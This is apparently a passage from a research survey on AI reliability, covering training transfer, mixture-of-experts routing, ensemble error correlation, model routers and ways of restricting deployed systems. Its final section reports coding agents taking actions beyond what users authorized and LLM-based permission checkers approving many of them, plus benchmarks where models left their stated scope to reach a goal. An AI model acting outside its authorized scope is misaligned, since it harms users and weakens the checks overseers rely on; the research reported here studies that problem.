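Training a model on one question format may not improve its accuracy on another, even when the subject stays the same. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to work out what characters in a story or conversation believe. Training on one dataset raised accuracy on its yes-or-no questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. On questions about the same kind of conversations that required a list of characters instead, the trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43.0% before training.

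Sarangi and Salam trained the model on seven combinations of three datasets and tested it on a fourth. Accuracy stayed between 56.9% and 61.8%, close to the original 59.2%, and training on all three datasets didn't help. In another test, the model scored 94.2% on a harder level of question that it hadn't trained on, but only 73.3% on the easiest level. They suggest that it had learned patterns in the templates used to write the stories.

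Agents can have a similar problem when their interface changes, which determines how they call a tool and see the result. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on a larger model's successful attempts at tasks. On one set of multi-step tasks, training with a single interface raised success on that interface from 44.6% to 53.8% but lowered success on a second interface, which used the text format JSON, from 33.5% to 0.1%.

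The agent still had the ability to work out the tasks. Lee and colleagues showed this by separating two kinds of training for the first interface. Training only on examples of solved tasks from other interfaces left success at 8.5%. Training only on how to use the first interface, with the solution already given, left it at 32.5%. Combining the two raised it to 58.8%.

Training on three interfaces avoided the collapse and raised success with JSON to 50.2%. It also used more examples, so the variety of interfaces may not explain the whole gain. On interfaces left out of training, the resulting agent always did better than the worst single-interface agent, but it didn't always do better than the starting model. Reinforcement learning on a single interface generally left success on the other interfaces at or above its starting level.

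The model trained to reason about beliefs mostly failed to gain a skill that worked elsewhere, while the single-interface agents lost an ability the starting model had. An operator who expects tools to change should therefore test a specialized agent on several interfaces, even if its tasks will stay the same.

### More kinds of input, more ways to fail

Irrelevant features of an input can also affect a general model more than a task-specific one. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye et al., 2026) tested two broadly pre-trained medical models and three task-specific ones on detecting bowel injury from scans. Among patients with no abdominal injury, the broad models correctly ruled out bowel injury in 84% and 100% of cases. Among patients with a healthy bowel but an injured liver, spleen or kidney, those figures were 51 and 50 percentage points lower. The drop for the task-specific models was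 between 12 and 41 points.

Raythatha and colleagues think the broad models respond to general signs of damage, such as free fluid, without identifying which organ is injured. But the broad models were also set to raise alarms more readily. They caught 79% and 91% of bowel injuries, compared with 41% to 74% for the task-specific models. The task-specific model that caught 74% lost 41 points, almost as many as the broad models. The choice of threshold may therefore explain much of the difference. The test also included only 108 patients without a bowel injury.

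A system that accepts more kinds of input also has more ways to fail. A specialized system that can only answer "pay" or "hold" may choose wrongly, but it can't invent a refund policy or follow instructions hidden in an invoice. Each additional kind of input also needs its own testing, because a system that handles invoices reliably may still fail on contracts. Showing that the severe failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for each of ten kinds of input would take about 300,000 trials without a severe failure. An operator can reduce the testing needed by excluding some inputs in advance, much as a company might keep its driverless cars off freeways. Testing matters more when many organizations rely on the same general model, since they may all encounter the same rare failure.

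## Mixture-of-experts models: specialization inside a general model

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters. Li and Wicker report in *Variational Routing* (2026) that every open model then in the top fifty of LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, used this design. If each expert handled its own kind of task, such a model might avoid some of the interference that breadth can cause. But it can fail in an additional way, by picking the wrong experts.

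### How routing works

In a language model, the experts usually replace one part of a layer, called the feed-forward network, and all tokens share the rest of the layer. A small component called the router chooses among the experts. It does this separately in each layer, so one token may pass through dozens of different sets of experts. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, describes the standard procedure, which is equivalent to the following steps:

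1. The router takes the list of numbers u that represents the token and computes a score l_i for each expert i.
2. It selects the set S of the K experts with the highest scores.
3. It turns their scores into weights that add up to 1: g_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_{j∈S} exp(l_j).
4. The model runs only those experts and adds their weighted outputs: y = Σ_{i∈S} g_i E_i(u).

Suppose a layer has four experts and K is 2. Each expert actually outputs a long list of numbers, but this example uses a single number for each.

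| Expert | Score | Weight | Output if run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −6 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4, or about 8.4. Experts 3 and 4 don't run, so they use no computation, but the computer still has to store them.

A mixture model has two parameter counts. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open mixture model, has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, note that Mixtral nevertheless matches or beats Llama 2, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, on standard benchmarks.

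During training, a router may start sending most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn very little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. This spreads tokens across all the experts, but doesn't ensure that they learn different things.

### What the experts specialize in

The name suggests that a model might have one expert for medicine and another for law. Measurements give a more complicated picture.

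*DBES* scored how much a model's pattern of expert use in one field differs from its patterns in other fields, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.58 for medicine and 0.56 for law. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 and 0.39, so its expert use overlapped more across fields.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing. They listed the most heavily used experts for each of nine fields and measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight experts with seven in common would score 0.78. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models they tested. They describe a "standing committee" of experts that handles sentence structure and reasoning in every field, while less-used experts supply specialized knowledge.

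Their method may exaggerate the sharing. By default, they recorded the router's scores only at the last token of each multiple-choice question, and such questions probably end similarly whatever the subject. *DBES* looked at whole passages and found that an expert stayed active through ten consecutive tokens in fewer than 1% of cases, which would be surprising if the same few experts handled nearly every token.

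An expert may specialize in something narrower than a field. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the text that most activated them. The descriptions were mostly of small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) measured which individual neurons, the smallest units within an expert, mattered most in different fields. In the model OLMoE, the overlap in these neurons between fields was 24% over all tokens and 48% over tokens that occurred in every field. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difference between fields, but the model still used different neurons for the same word in different contexts. The neurons specific to one field were often inside experts that served several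 fields.

An operator therefore can't expect to remove the "medical expert" and use it as a small medical model. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) tried something similar. It selected the eight most important experts in each layer and built a smaller dense model from them. On average, 4.3 of the eight were the same regardless of which field the text used for selection came from. Changing about a quarter of the selected experts altered final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

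It is also unclear how much specialization helps. *DBES* calls it necessary but not sufficient for good performance, but its results don't show that it is necessary, because specialization went with better scores in coding and math but not in every other field. *DBES* also reports that accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66% to 94.48% when fine-tuning steered tokens toward experts already specialized in those fields. It calls this an absolute gain of 42.8%, although the difference is 28.5 points. Without a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it is hard to tell how much the steering contributed.

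### Added capacity and separated tasks

A mixture-of-experts model could lose less reliability to generality because it has more total parameters for a given amount of computation. With that extra capacity, it might not have to drop distinctions that matter to only one task. But the extra experts need training. In Cui and colleagues' work on embedding models, copying parts of a dense model to create experts brought no gain by itself.

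Routing could also reduce interference between tasks during training. If tax questions and chess games use different experts, a training step on one leaves the other's experts unchanged, and gradients can conflict only in the parameters that both use. The benefit is smaller when fields share more experts, and it does not extend to the rest of each layer, which every token uses.

Herbst and colleagues provide indirect evidence of separation. They tested how well a single neuron's activity could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. Neurons in mixture models identified concepts better than neurons in dense models, which more often responded to several unrelated concepts. The result held when they compared OLMoE, which has about 7 billion total parameters and 1 billion active ones, with a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. But they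 picked the best expert in the whole model for each concept, which gave the mixture models more candidates. The test also did not measure how reliably the models answer.

Sun and colleagues show mathematically how separation could make a model more robust. They assume that each kind of input has its own relevant features and that random noise affects all features. In the simplest case, each kind has one feature with variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and each kind makes up a share p of the inputs. The best weights for a linear model are then:

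- dense model: p / (p + σ²)
- expert for that kind of input: 1 / (1 + σ²)

With four equally common kinds of input and a noise variance of 0.25, the dense model's weight is 0.5 and the expert's is 0.8. The dense model's weight is smaller because it uses all four features, three of which contain only noise for any given input. Its mean squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the expert.

This advantage depends on how accurate the router is. In the same example, an input sent to the wrong expert produces an error of 1.16, so the mixture does worse than the dense model if the router misroutes more than about 31% of inputs. Sun and colleagues assume nearly perfect routing, which they argue is realistic when the kinds of input are easy to tell apart.

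Another experiment tested the idea indirectly on real language models. It added noise to the internal activity of a frozen model and trained simple classifiers to read it. Classifiers with routed experts were more robust to the noise than a single linear classifier. The language model was the same in both cases, so the result supports the mechanism but provides little evidence on whether mixture language models are more reliable.

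A small image-classification experiment found almost no difference in accuracy between dense and mixture-of-experts models. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers with 11.44 million parameters each on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The dense model was 87.86% accurate, a mixture that ran all eight experts was 88.24% accurate, and a mixture that ran two of the eight was 88.16% accurate. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Only the last part of each mixture model contained experts, and ten categories of everyday pictures may give experts little opportunity to specialize.

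### Small changes that alter the route

In the four-expert example, expert 2's score is only 0.1 higher than expert 3's. If a slight change in the input raises expert 3's score from 0.9 to 1.1, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the layer's output drops from about 8.4 to 5.4. A dense layer has no such jumps. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls the gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one the routing margin. Small errors can easily change which experts a token is sent to when this margin is small, but not when it is large.

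A mixture model may give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that when experts' scores are nearly tied, these differences can change which experts are selected from one run or machine to the next. Rounding can affect dense models too, but in a mixture model a tiny difference can switch an entire sub-network. Exact integer arithmetic removes this source of variation, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice of expert.

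Li and Wicker made small random changes to a Qwen mixture-of-experts model's internal representation of each token and measured how the selection of experts changed. The overlap between the experts selected before and after was 0.94 with the smallest amount of noise and 0.53 with ten times as much. In IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite model, Li found that the instability was concentrated in certain groups of layers, especially the last few.

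Changes to the model can have a similar effect. Rokah and colleagues found that as they moved the parameters further from their trained values, loss rose more sharply in their mixture models than in the dense model. They attribute this to inputs switching experts. Fine-tuning also changes parameters, so it may send inputs to different experts too.

Switching to a different expert doesn't always change the output much. If expert 3's output in the example had been 4, the same as expert 2's, the switch would have lowered the layer's output only from 8.4 to 8.3. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, showed mathematically that a mixture is most fragile where the router weights two experts about equally and their outputs differ a lot.

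They then attacked image models with very small pixel changes chosen to do the most damage. The attacks often changed which experts were selected, but the mixture model still made fewer errors than a dense model using roughly similar compute (12.4 billion operations per image for the mixture and 8.9 billion for the dense model). They concluded that experts near a routing boundary probably give similar outputs. A larger dense model, using 17.9 billion operations per image, did about as well as the mixture.

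This puts the two hoped-for benefits in conflict. Routing errors are harmless when experts overlap a lot, but that overlap wastes capacity. Reducing it separates tasks better but makes routing errors more damaging. Puigcerver and colleagues' vision models are also several years old, and the experts in current language models may not overlap to the same degree.

### Calibration

Li and Wicker suspected that routing contributes to overconfidence, because a standard router commits fully to its top experts even when others score almost as well. Their method learns a range of plausible scores for each token instead of one fixed score per expert. It draws several sets of scores from that range, averages the resulting probabilities and then selects the top experts as usual. They tested it on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

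| Model | ECE, standard router | ECE, variational router | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.252 | 0.015 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen | 0.127 | 0.014 | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.168 | 0.054 | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Calibration improved greatly, with almost no loss of accuracy and about 1% more computation. Routing also became more stable. Li's thesis, an earlier stage of the same work, reports that overlap under noise rose from 0.650 to 0.897 in Granite. The thesis and the later paper share a method and a model, so they aren't independent confirmations.

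These results show that changing the router can fix much of the overconfidence, but not that the router caused it. The standard versions had already been fine-tuned on the same kind of question, which can itself make a model overconfident. Li and Wicker's main comparison includes no dense model. Their baselines also leave out ordinary temperature scaling of the final answers, a simpler method that might have achieved much of the same improvement.

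Another experiment in the thesis is better evidence that routing plays some part. Li randomized the choice of experts in one layer at a time, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be chosen. This lowered calibration error in most middle and later layers and left accuracy there about the same, but it reduced accuracy considerably in the first two layers.

A router's own uncertainty is a poor warning of unfamiliar input, so an operator who wants to detect out-of-scope requests will need a better signal. In Granite, the standard router's uncertainty separated familiar questions from unfamiliar ones with an average AUROC of 0.65. Using the spread of the variational router's scores raised the average to 0.75, with 0.84 for medical questions but only 0.61 for easy science questions. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and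 colleagues, 2025) combined two complete networks, one trained on city streets and one on highways. The uncertainty of the component that weighted them was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar traffic scenes.

### Fair comparisons with dense models

Mixtral has no obvious dense counterpart for comparison. A dense model with 13 billion parameters would need similar computation per token but have much less capacity. One with 47 billion would have the same capacity but need over three times the computation. A researcher could also give both models the same training budget. Mixtral could look more reliable than the smaller dense model and less reliable than the larger one, even if its answers were the same in both comparisons.

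The studies made different choices:

| Study | Roughly equal | Result for the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Puigcerver and colleagues | Computation per image | Fewer errors under attack |
| Sun and colleagues | Total parameters | Less error from noise |
| Rokah and colleagues | Total parameters | Similar accuracy |

Even with one choice, the result can depend on the mixture's design. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) compared language models that used the same computation per token. Its new mixture had a higher loss than the dense model in an early trial and a slightly lower loss in the final version. A standard mixture had a lower loss than both. These figures don't measure reliability beyond average loss.

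To test whether experts reduce the reliability lost to generality, a researcher needs to train both a dense model and a mixture twice, once on a single task and once on many. If C_t is smaller for the mixture, the design has helped. Most of this work compares a broad mixture with a broad dense model, which can't answer the question.

### Reliability in large language models

The direct evidence for large language models covers little more than routing stability and calibration on multiple-choice questions, in models with up to 16 billion parameters. The leading open mixture-of-experts models are many times larger. Li and Wicker list larger models and longer answers as future work. Longer answers matter because an early change in routing can change a token, and every later token depends on that token.

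These studies don't measure how often a change of route makes a language model's final answer wrong. A developer with access to the model could test the effect of routing by recording the experts selected in one run and forcing the same selection in the next. If repeated answers then agreed much more often, routing would be a major cause of inconsistency. If they didn't, other causes, such as the random choice of tokens, would be more likely.

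## Ensembles and routing between models

An operator can also combine whole models. An ensemble runs several models, or one model several times, and merges the outputs into one answer. A router sends each input to a single model. This differs from the router inside a mixture-of-experts model, which selects sub-networks for each token. Both ensembles and routing between models could make a system more reliable without limiting any of its models to fewer tasks. Routing could also let an operator use a specialist model for the inputs it handles well and a general model for the rest.

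### Majority votes

Suppose three models each err on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the majority decides. The vote is wrong if at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, this happens on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of questions, about a seventh of one model's error rate. Now suppose that on half the questions all three models share one outcome, right or wrong, and that they are independent only on the other half. The vote then errs on 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.7% ≈ 2.9% of questions. Adding more models can't bring this below 2.5%, because a vote can't correct errors that every voter makes.

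Researchers usually describe this dependence by the correlation ρ between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. It is 0.5 in the second case above. A standard formula converts it into the number of independent votes that k models are worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 votes, and no number of models is worth more than two.

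*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of language models that give trading signals, points out that a vote's accuracy depends on how often all three voters are right together, as well as on the correlation between pairs. If the three models in the example tended to fail in pairs, the vote could err on up to 7.4% of questions with ρ still at 0.5, because two wrong models would outvote the right one.

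A majority vote that includes weaker models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. If one model errs on 5% of questions and the other two each err on 20%, the majority errs on 5.6% even when the errors are independent.

### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since models that get a question wrong are likely to choose its most plausible wrong option.

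Most of those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later studies have found much the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably select it.

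Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of 1,000 items, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some answers counted as shared errors may be defensible readings.

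No vote or router can succeed on a question that every available model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%. Perfect selection among the models could therefore have reached at most 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the 17. Multiple-choice tests may hide shared failures, because with enough models one will probably guess right. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found no question that every model missed when the answer options were shown. Without the options, the models all failed on the same 10 of 79.

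Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the following formula for the probability that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

In one study, 15 open models judged factual claims, and a simple classifier extracted each judgment from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

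By this formula, diversity seems to matter more for accurate models. If two models each err on 5% of claims, both would be wrong on 0.25% of claims if their errors were independent, 1.5% if the errors had a correlation of 0.26, and 2.0% if it were 0.36. In the two correlated cases, most of the joint errors would come from the correlation.

### Causes of shared errors

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so models can pick up the same misconceptions. In the larger set of models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised two models' agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points. But two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

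Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can also spread errors. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found signs of heavy distillation in most of the well-known models it tested, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher model made a rare error, cutting a list short in 2.25% of its outputs. A student trained to imitate it made the same error in about 1.5% of outputs under one training objective, and in none of 6,400 under another.

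An operator can choose models for an ensemble by how differently they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well a file-compression program could use one model's answers to shorten another's. Models whose answers had little structure in common also made fewer of the same mistakes on unrelated tests. Groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups chosen at random, which left most of the shared errors in place.

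### Several samples from one model

The simplest ensemble samples one model's answer to the same question several times and takes the most common one. As with the erratic and steady models described earlier, this helps only with errors that vary from run to run. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty samples from one model were typically worth only 1.1 independent votes, and thirty samples from different models would be worth 1.65.

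Varying the instructions may not help. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) had a model attempt competition math problems with a different strategy for each attempt, such as working backwards, and found no benefit. Longer reasoning can also make agreement less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The loss in accuracy was fairly small, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the result.

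### Several general models

A vote among different models draws on more independent information, but it works well only when the models are similar in quality. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder test, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models often outvoted it. A group of different models with similar accuracy did about 2.7 points better than repeated samples from the best model. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between samples of one model.

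### Specialists combined with a general model

A specialist is trained on different data from a general model, so it might make different mistakes, and it can also do a different part of the job. In *Rethinking Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026), a general model was less accurate than specialists at tasks such as detecting objects and predicting how they will move, but giving it a small supporting task improved every specialist. For predicted movement, the average error was 1.34 for the specialist alone, 5.39 for the general model alone and 0.81 for the two together. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues report that combining general language models with medical specialists beat either kind alone on three clinical tasks.

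The 2026 GermEval shared task, a German competition, tested voting among narrower and broader models. Teams had to label tweets from a right-wing extremist network for calls to action, hostility to the democratic order, violence and defamation. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, came first on all four subtasks by taking a majority vote among nine fine-tuned models, chosen partly because they made different errors.

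Their "generalists" were fine-tuned on all four subtasks and their "specialists" on one, so both are specialists in the sense used here. The comparison is still valuable because it is nearly matched, with the same starting models, training methods and subtask data for both. Specialists performed about as well as generalists, so the extra breadth did little or no harm. Pan's combined reward model, by contrast, lost 8 to 15 points, perhaps because it had only 400 million parameters, while the GermEval models had 7 to 128 billion. But the four subtasks are also closely related, and Steigerwald and colleagues ran no significance tests.

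It is less clear how much the voters' independence contributed to the win. Adding three specialist voters to six generalist ones changed the test scores by between −0.1 and +2.3 points, and some of that change could come simply from having more voters. On the democratic-order subtask, one group of voters barely agreed with the rest, partly because it had never trained on the most common label and couldn't predict it. All the submissions were ensembles, so the hidden test doesn't show how well a single model would have done.

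### Deep ensembles and larger models

A deep ensemble combines the predictions of several copies of a neural network, each trained from a different random starting point. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) popularized this method as a way to get better estimates of confidence. It works well compared with a single network. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods tested on small images. But its calibration error was 0.007 on ordinary images and 0.206 on heavily corrupted ones, which means its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely on the corrupted images.

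An ensemble also uses more computation than one of its members, so a larger single model is a fairer comparison. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that one larger image network could match an ensemble's accuracy, confidence estimates and robustness to new data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proved that, for a simplified kind of network, an infinitely large ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

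Language models trained on limited data seem to be an exception. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same 200 million tokens and projected how far their loss could fall. The projected limit was 3.43 for enlarging a single model and 3.34 for adding more 300-million-parameter models to an ensemble. They suggest that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separately trained copies learn different ones. Dern and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because their simplified networks use fixed random features. Kim and colleagues also distilled an ensemble of eight into one model that kept 83% of the gain from ensembling.

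These results concern average loss on far less text than commercial models use. They don't show whether ensembles prevent rare failures better than larger models do. In the liver-scan study, disagreement among five versions of a model was the best warning of failure, but the study didn't test a larger single model.

### Routing to a specialist or a general model

A router's value depends on its own errors. Let q be the share of inputs outside the specialist's scope. Let a be the share of in-scope inputs that the router wrongly sends to the general model, and b the share of out-of-scope inputs that it wrongly sends to the specialist. The total error rate is

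(1 − q)[(1 − a)s_in + a g_in] + q[(1 − b)g_out + b s_out]

where s and g are the error rates of the specialist and the general model inside and outside that scope. The earlier break-even example used invented rates of 1% and 40% for the specialist and 2% and 5% for the general model. If 10% of inputs are out of scope, the specialist alone errs on 4.9% of inputs and the general model alone on 2.3%. A router gives these results:

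| Router error (a = b) | Total error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 2.7% |

The router stops being useful once it misdirects about 20% of inputs. Sending an out-of-scope input to the specialist raises the chance of an error by 35 percentage points, while sending an in-scope input to the general model raises it by one point. An operator can therefore reduce errors by sending doubtful cases to the general model. A router that misdirects 30% of in-scope inputs but only 2% of out-of-scope ones would bring total error down to 1.7%.

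Real routers are much better at recognizing a field than at predicting which model will answer a particular question correctly. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from a published routing benchmark:

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 |
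| A correct model whenever there is one | 91.6 |

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the best router did almost as well as choosing one model per dataset, but neither came close to perfect selection. When at most three of 20 small models could answer a question, two of the leading routers got it right less than 25% of the time. Several routers, including a commercial one, did not reliably beat the best single model.

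Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by only about 0.2 points on average, and even the best was 10.6 to 29.4 points below perfect selection. They explain that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, which helps little on questions that only a few models can answer. Using ten times more training data and larger, better-trained routers raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

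This is less discouraging for a hospital that wants to send X-rays to a specialist model and everything else to a general one, because the router only needs to recognize the kind of input. But real requests may be harder to sort than benchmark questions, which tend to look alike within a dataset.

### Many organizations using one model

Errors can also be correlated across organizations that rely on the same general model. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. The expected number of failures is one a day whether or not they share a model. If their failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is below one in a million. If they always fail together, the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 1%. Sharing a model could therefore do much more harm if the companies depend on one another or if customers have nowhere else to go.

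The best available evidence comes from a simulation of hiring rather than a record of real failures. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate résumés, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so a shared rejection is not necessarily an error.

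Diversity among models also had drawbacks in the simulation. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than randomly chosen models but whose errors were more alike. When each applicant could accept only one job, those who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms shared a model, because the favored applicants had more offers to choose from.

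Replacing one general model with many specialists would not necessarily make failures independent, because the specialists may share a starting model. Developers built both BioMistral, a medical model, and SaulLM, a legal one, from Mistral 7B. In Jung and Gonen's test, both supplied details about invented terms more often than Mistral 7B did. An organization that wants a backup with different failures should therefore check what the backup was built from. A system with different training data or a different method, such as a rule-based check in ordinary software, is more likely to fail independently than another product fine-tuned from the same model.

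## Restricting what a system is used for

Ensembles and routers change how a system arrives at an answer. An operator can also prevent failures by restricting the system's use to keep out inputs it would handle badly.

### Means of restriction

A hospital that wants software only to sort appointment requests could use a small classifier that can do nothing else, or a general chatbot restricted to that job. The chatbot would still be able to write poems and give medical advice, so the hospital would depend on the restrictions to prevent this.

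The classifier and the chatbot can also fail differently. If a patient writes about chest pain, the classifier has to pick one of its categories and may file the message under "prescription refill". The chatbot may recognize an emergency, but its instructions may limit it to discussing appointments.

Operators commonly restrict a system in five ways. Most of the guarantees below come from ordinary software around the model and hold only if that software works correctly.

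| Restriction | What it guarantees | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input form | Only the listed kinds of input reach the model | Handling unusual but valid entries |
| Limited tools and permissions | The system can't take actions it has no access to | Using the remaining tools sensibly |
| Checked output format | The answer has the expected form | Getting the answer right |
| Instruction to refuse off-topic requests | Nothing | Recognizing and refusing them |
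| Referral to a person | A person decides the cases that a fixed rule selects | Any selection that depends on the model's judgment |

A form made only of menus and number fields blocks off-topic questions and hidden instructions, but adding a single free-text box makes both possible again.

Enforcing an output format improves the structure of outputs much more than their accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of blocking any token that would break the required format when a model calls a software tool. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and their accuracy did not change. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 5.5. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also found wrong values in correctly structured outputs.

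Enforcing a strict output format can even make results worse. In *ExtractBench* (2026), models from three providers copied information from documents into complex forms. Turning on the providers' format enforcement lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. Most of this drop came from the résumé form, which all three providers' systems rejected as unsupported. Without that form, the share fell from 48% to 46%.

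### Permissions, refusals and referrals

A customer-service bot with no access to the payment system can't issue a refund, but it can still promise one, which may cost the company money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

Some coding agents use a second model to decide whether each action is within the user's permission. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three such products on 128 software-maintenance tasks. The checking models approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

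Stronger checking models did not reliably help, because the main problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that nobody had stated. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files but didn't mention that colleagues' files were off-limits. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits and reran the tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8% of runs. Their statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were probably clearer than a typical user's instructions.

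*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from another benchmark, where removing an explicit statement of scope raised one agent's rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%. Stating the scope is less effective when it conflicts with the goal. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models goals they could reach only by leaving the stated scope, and the models stayed within it in 34% to 87% of runs. Violations should be rarer where a permitted route exists.

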